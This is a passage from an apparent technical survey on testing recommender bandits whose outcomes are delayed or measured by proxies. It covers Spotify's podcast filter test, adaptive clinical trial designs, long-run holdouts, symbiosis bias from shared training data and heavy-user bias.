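The coupled method likely performed poorly in part because it assumes each arm's predictions are too high or too low by a fixed amount. Sridhar and colleagues found that this bias also depended on the query, and that accounting for the query reduced the error in predicting the bias by 5–13%. A recommender would have a similar problem if it overrated horror films for some viewers and underrated them for others, because no single adjustment for horror films would be right.

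The fallback to the ordinary bandit might not trigger when it should. As printed, the algorithm scores the coupled learner partly on predicted rewards without subtracting their estimated bias, so a model that overrates some arms could make that learner look better than it is. Scoring both learners only on true rewards would avoid this problem but be noisier.

### When the outcome is both doubtful and late

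These methods handle bias, but they assume that the true outcome is available promptly. MLA-UCB receives it after every pull, and the Audited Surrogate Bandit receives it immediately after paying for it. Sridhar and colleagues leave delayed feedback to future work. The assumption holds for a survey sent right after a video, but not for one sent two months later.

For its first 60 days, a new podcast with a 60-day outcome has no average to correct. The *Impatient Bandit* algorithm of Zhang and colleagues at Spotify instead uses a prior fitted to older shows, so it handles the delay but relies on the prior being right.

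*An Online Meta-Level Adaptive Design Framework with Targeted Learning Inference* (Zhang, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems in clinical trials. Patients join a trial over time and receive one of two treatments. Doctors measure several early outcomes before the final one, and any of these could guide which treatment the next patients receive.

The method keeps every early outcome and the final outcome as candidates for guiding treatment, and reassesses them as final outcomes arrive. For patients whose final outcome is known, it estimates how they would have done if each candidate had guided their treatment, using only the data available when they joined. These estimates are doubly robust, as in offline evaluation. For the next patients, the method uses the candidate with the highest lower confidence limit. This rule favours candidates that have done well with little uncertainty.

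In one simulation, 50 patients joined at each of 50 steps. Four early outcomes arrived one to four steps after treatment, and the final outcome arrived after five. The table shows what the average final outcome would be if a single outcome guided treatment throughout, counting only patients whose outcomes had all arrived by each step. Random assignment would score zero.

| Step | First early outcome | Third | Fourth | Final outcome |
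|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −0.016 | 0.078 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| 21 | −0.008 | 0.145 | 0.177 | 0.173 |
| 50 | −0.001 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.234 |

At step 11 of the trial, the third early outcome was the most useful because it balanced speed and accuracy, but by step 50 it was better to wait for the final outcome. The first early outcome never helped. The method was not given this information in advance, but it gradually moved to the later outcomes, and from step 23 it had the second-lowest regret of the seven designs. In a second simulation, all the early outcomes favoured the right treatment, and the first gave the clearest signal. The method mostly used the first outcome, and after step 21 its regret matched that of a design that had used that outcome from the start.

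A simulation based on data from 215 patients in an HIV-care trial compared the adaptive method with a simple rule that always switched to the latest outcome available. The final outcome was the share of 250 days that a patient remained in care, and the earliest was the share of the first 50 days. The earliest outcome was the best guide overall because using it helped many patients sooner. The simple rule switched away from it too early and did worse, while the adaptive method mostly kept using the first two outcomes.

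This method would be difficult to apply to a recommender. It can't assess the early outcomes until some final ones are complete. That took 10% of the simulated trial, but would take 60 days for a podcast. The method also relies on having only two treatments. In the simulations, each patient had at least a 10% chance of getting either one, so no weight could exceed 9. If an app showed 1,000 videos equally often, evaluating a policy that always chose one video would require weights of 1,000.

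Esposito and colleagues showed that an early signal doesn't help in the worst case if its relation to the outcome can change arbitrarily. A method for outcomes that are both uncertain and delayed therefore has to assume that something learned from older items still applies. It could assume less than the Bayesian filter does, for example by increasing the uncertainty in a show's forecast when recent shows have turned out differently from theirs. But the evidence for this would come from shows released at least 60 days earlier.

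## Testing the learner on real users

Simulations and logged data can rule out a bad learner, but only a live test can show whether a promising one improves the long-term outcome. That outcome takes time to observe, which slows down the test as well as the learning.

### The earliest useful reading

Lee and colleagues divide the minimum length of a test into three stages. In the first, the learner has no complete rewards to learn from. In the second, the team enrols users while the trained learner makes the recommendations. In the third, the team waits for the last of those users' outcomes. If the learner's reward takes 7 days, enrolment takes 14 and the outcome takes 60, the full result arrives on day 81.

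Extra traffic shortens only the enrolment. With twice as many users a day, the team could enrol the same number in a week and have its result on day 74. Or it could keep the 14-day enrolment and detect an effect about 30% smaller, but the result would still arrive on day 81. Even with unlimited traffic, the result couldn't arrive before day 67. A Bayesian filter shortens the first stage instead. If it can start learning after one day of listening, the result arrives on day 75.

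The learner may also need more time after its first rewards arrive. When Lee and colleagues delayed the reward in a simulation, the learning curve shifted by the length of the delay, and with a 14-day delay the bandit still hadn't converged after 60 days. They recommend deciding before the test when the learner will count as trained, since a team that decided afterwards could choose the start date that made its learner look best. Leaving out the training period can also make a learner that explores heavily look better than it is, because the results then exclude the rewards lost while learning. In a catalogue that keeps changing, those losses recur with every new item.

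Tests this long are unusual but feasible. According to Sigerson and colleagues, at least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more, and Airbnb's tests of pricing algorithms typically last four months.

### Spotify's test of the filter

Zhang and colleagues report a two-month A/B test of the Bayesian filter involving hundreds of millions of Spotify users. The test changed the order of podcasts in the "Shows you might like" row, which holds up to 20 shows that the user has never listened to. Spotify did not change the earlier step that narrows millions of shows to a personal list of candidates.

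Both groups' rankings used the stickiness score, which multiplies the chance of a first listen by the expected number of active days over 60 days. They differed only in how they estimated the active days. The control used data from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, and gave the same fixed value to every show without such listeners. The treatment used the version of the filter with listener features, so it could also learn from incomplete listening histories.

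Spotify counted a *discovery* when someone first listened to part of an episode of a show. It credited the discovery and the next 60 days of listening to an impression only if the user reached the show through that recommendation. If they ignored the recommendation and searched for the show a week later, the impression received no credit.

| Change per impression | Recently released shows | All shows |
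|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | Up nearly 30% | Slightly down |
| 60-day active days | Up over 50% | Up 7% |
| 60-day return days | Up over 50% | Up over 10% |
| 60-day minutes | Up over 50% | Up over 10% |

Impressions hardly changed, rising by 2.15% for recent releases and falling by 0.02% overall, so the gains came from choosing different shows or showing them to different people.

Most of the improvement for recent releases came from extra discoveries. If discoveries rose by 30% and active days by 50%, each discovery led to only about 15% more active days. The rise in discoveries is surprising because both groups used the same model to predict the chance of a first listen. One possible explanation is that the filter predicts more active days for people whose tastes match those of a show's early listeners, and these people are probably also more likely to try the show.

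Six months after the test, the researchers had enough data to measure how sticky each recent show was. The treatment had shifted impressions from the less sticky half of these shows towards the stickiest, which is good evidence that the early forecasts were identifying better shows. Spotify then tested the method on other rows and on its podcast page before rolling it out to all users.

The control had no information about how sticky a new show was, so the 50% gain measures the value of using early listening data at all. A simpler method, such as multiplying each show's first-week return days by a fixed number, might have achieved much of that gain, but no group in the test used one.

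The test also didn't include Thompson sampling. The treatment ranked shows by their posterior means and did no deliberate exploration, which wasn't a priority for the teams running the test. In the earlier two-outcome example, this rule would always place show A above show B if people were equally likely to try them, despite a 37% chance that B was better. Spotify could manage without exploration partly because people also find podcasts through search and other parts of the app. A platform whose users see little besides recommendations would have much less data on the shows it ranked low.

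Finally, the metrics measure listening credited to one row, not retention or satisfaction. Some of that listening may have replaced other listening. In Spotify's earlier test on this row, listening to newly discovered shows rose much more than overall podcast listening.

Thompson sampling has done well in a different live test. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a six-week experiment on a short-video platform with billions of users. The existing system predicted whether each user would finish a video, and the treatment replaced that prediction with a random draw from its posterior. Positive interactions with new videos rose by between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. The daily number of people predicted to have had a satisfying interaction, based on a model of survey answers, also rose. But the system learned almost immediately whether someone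 had finished a video, so this test didn't involve a long delay. The two experiments support the filter and Thompson sampling separately, but neither tested them together.

### What to watch after launch

A proxy that passed its tests can stop tracking the outcome, so a team should keep comparing the two as outcomes arrive. It should compare them separately for each category of show, and for new and established shows, because an overall figure can hide a failure. Chen simulates a case in which 30% of users are heavy users, for whom each point on the proxy is worth 0.8 points of the outcome. If a point is worth nothing for the other 70%, the casual users, the average is 0.24. A team using that average would overvalue a change that raised the proxy only among casual users, since the change would not improve the outcome.

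Lee and colleagues recommend regularly checking whether the proxy still ranks the arms in the right order, although they call this a coarse guard. They also recommend monitoring the outcome itself and keeping the old system as a fallback. A podcast service also needs a random slice, a small share of users who get randomly chosen shows. Shows that the learner stops recommending attract few further listeners, so without the slice the service might never find out that its forecasts for those shows were too low.

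The team should also check *calibration*, which is whether forecast intervals contain the true value as often as they should. On day 7, it can save a forecast for each show with an 80% interval, then compare it with the completed outcome. If the learner is well calibrated, about 160 of 200 intervals should contain the true value, and random variation would usually leave the count between 149 and 171. If only 130 did, the learner would be overconfident and would probably explore too little.

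The shows that the system promotes most heavily need a separate check, because it picks them for their high forecasts, and some forecasts could be high through luck. If the prior is correct, the filter already corrects for that luck, and even the highest forecasts are right on average. If these shows consistently fall short of their forecasts, the prior is wrong or promotion has brought in a less interested audience.

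Some errors show up well before day 60. The filter forecasts each day separately, so on day 7 the team can save the forecast for day 14 and check it a week later. Errors in the forecasts for the second month still take two months to find.

Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated even if the new recommender doesn't benefit users, because the listening they correctly predict may replace something else. To detect this, a company needs a *long-run holdout*, a random group of users who stay on the old system. Experts at the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues agreed that nobody can validate a surrogate index without some long experiments. Even a few are useful, though keeping an old system running takes engineering work and denies some users a better service.

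The holdout should last long enough for retention effects to develop. If the effect on daily active users takes a month to reach half its final size, as participants reported for social media, a two-month holdout will measure 75% of it and a six-month holdout 98%. Comparing a small holdout with all other users, instead of with a group of equal size, reduces the standard error by almost 30% with little extra effort.

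The analysis must include users who leave. Li (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, warns that a change can look good at first and neutral later while losing value because users have left. Suppose the control and treatment groups each start with 1,000 people, and after two months 930 remain in the control group and 900 in the treatment group. If everyone who remains listens on ten days a month, listening per active user is the same in both groups, but total listening is about 3% lower in the treatment group.

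### Treatments that keep changing

Companies rarely go six months without changing their recommenders, so Netflix periodically runs a "cumulative holdback", in which a control group keeps the old recommender while another group receives each improvement as Netflix releases it. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* reports one that covered 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days from February to April 2025. The group that received the improvements watched 0.37% more hours and played something on 0.21% more days than the control group. These effects held steady or grew during the test.

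These figures average over two months in which the recommender kept improving, so they don't measure the effect of the final version. If Netflix had made a single change on day 31 that raised viewing by 0.6%, the average increase over the 60 days would have been only 0.3%, and members would have had 30 days to react to the change. Sigerson and colleagues list both estimating the long-term effect of the final version and separating the effects of the individual changes as unsolved problems.

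A bandit keeps learning, so its behavior changes even when engineers don't change its code. To test one, a team should freeze the code but let the learning continue, because a frozen posterior would include no data on shows released after the test began.

A surrogate index can also misestimate the effect of a lasting change, because an index fitted to past users forecasts what people with certain early signals will do under the old recommender. When it is applied to a two-week test, it in effect forecasts two weeks of the new system followed by a return to the old one. Suppose each week of the new system adds 0.05 active days that week and nothing afterwards. A correct index would predict a gain of 0.1 active days from the test, but running the new system for eight weeks would add 0.4.

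### Learners that share data

In an ordinary A/B test, both recommenders may train on data from all users. If one explores, its users see the weaker items it tries, but the other can learn from the results without showing those items to its own users. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. They studied an experiment that assigned whole countries to a system that promoted recently published content. Among the control countries, engagement with such content was higher where users had similar viewing habits to those in treated countries. This correlation is what one would expect if the control system had learned from the treated countries' data, but it doesn't prove that it did.

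The bias can even make the worse recommender win. Suppose exploring loses 2 plays per 100 recommendations, and its discoveries add 5 plays for every group that trains on the data. If only a tenth of users receive the exploring system, the discoveries add just 2.

| Plays per 100 recommendations | Exploring system | Non-exploring system | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system serves everyone | 103 | 100 | – |
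| Half of users get each | 103 | 105 | 104 |
| 90% get the non-exploring system | 100 | 102 | 101.8 |

These figures assume a baseline of 100 plays. The non-exploring system comes out ahead by 2 plays in both tests, although launching it to everyone would leave users worse off. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that a test can favor the worse algorithm when that algorithm explores too little. If the worse algorithm explores too much, the test still identifies the better one. They suggest gradually giving the apparent winner more traffic. If average performance across all users then falls, as it does here from 104 to 101.8, the test probably favored the worse system.

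Training each system only on its own users' data removes the leak. Guo, Naeff and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System*, tested both shared and separate data at Meta with a UCB rule for short videos. During three weeks of shared data, the exploring group's lead in plays rose and then shrank. After the team separated the data for two more weeks, the lead grew again to around 0.5%, a recovery that a fading novelty effect would not explain.

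But a learner with a small share of the data may do worse than it would after launch. In the two-outcome example, early results from 300 listeners reduced the variance of the late outcome from 1 to 0.73. A group with 5% of the traffic would have only 15 listeners, whose early results would reduce the variance only to 0.95. Brennan and colleagues add that having less data may worsen one algorithm's performance more than the other's, especially if the groups differ in size.

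Su and colleagues split the videos as well as the users, so that, say, 5% of users explore 5% of the catalogue. Each video then gets about as much exploration as it would after a full launch. In one test, the treatment reserved some places for new and little-seen videos. About 50% more videos received at least 10,000 positive interactions within three months, counted after the extra promotion had ended. An ordinary test would have missed this, because users in both groups would have been shown videos from the same catalogue. The drawback of splitting the videos is that each user can see only a small part of the catalogue.

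### Missing users and missing experiments

Short tests overrepresent frequent users. Suppose half of a service's users visit daily and the other half have a 1-in-30 chance of visiting on any given day. A 14-day enrolment period captures all of the daily users but only about 38% of the others, so daily users make up 73% of the sample. If a new recommender adds 0.2 active days for daily users and removes 0.1 for occasional ones, the true average effect is +0.05, but the test estimate will be about +0.12. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows that heavy users can contribute much of the bias in short tests and proposes a resampling method to correct for it. No correction can recover the effect on people who never appear without assuming that they resemble those who do.

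Measuring results per impression gives heavy users even more weight. In Spotify's test, someone who saw 100 recommendations counted 100 times as much as someone who saw one. To count everyone equally, a team can average each user's results first, then average across users.

The archive of long experiments is unrepresentative too. Teams cut short tests with very large effects and reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. The archive contains few harmful changes, so a team that checks a proxy against it has to assume that the proxy would detect harm as well as it detects benefit. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes a way to predict a new test's long-term effect from its early results and a large set of completed experiments. The method treats each experiment as a draw from the same population, an assumption that selective stopping makes less plausible.

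A company could instead choose some tests at random, before seeing any results, and keep them running unless they cause serious harm. If it ran 200 tests a year and extended 5% of them, it would gain ten long experiments. These would be most useful for judging changes similar to those tested. Workshop participants warned that an index based on old notification tests can become outdated as the notifications change. One participant thought broader measures could work across different kinds of test. Sigerson and colleagues suggest grouping tests by how the changes affect users, so a notification test and a ranking test might belong together if both changes work by bringing people back more often.

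### Matching the repair to the symptom

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts are too high or too low for nearly all shows | Listening habits have changed | Refit the prior to recently completed shows |
| Forecasts are right on average, but too many intervals miss | The prior understates the variation between shows or listeners | Refit the covariances and widen the intervals in the meantime |
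| Forecasts fail for one category or age of show | One prior covers shows with different listening patterns | Add a feature or fit a separate prior |
| The early signal ranks shows backwards | Raising the signal no longer raises the outcome | Return to the old system and drop the signal |
| Forecasts are accurate, but the holdout group does just as well | The extra listening replaces something else | Choose a broader outcome |
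| Listening rises, but surveyed users are no happier | Listening is a poor measure of value | Change the outcome |
| The random slice reveals good shows that the learner rarely recommends | The learner explores too little | Add Thompson sampling or reserve places for new shows |
| Overall results fall as the apparent winner gets more traffic | The groups share data | Repeat the test with separate data |

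If heavily promoted shows fall short of their forecasts, the team can look for the cause by checking how the same shows do in the random slice. If they fall short there too, the team should refit the prior. If they do well there and badly elsewhere, promotion is probably reaching the wrong people, and better listener features would help more than refitting the prior.

Refitting also takes time, because the new prior needs shows with complete 60-day histories, and checking its full forecasts then takes another 60 days. So if the early signal has started to rank shows backwards, the team should switch back to the old system before looking for the cause.
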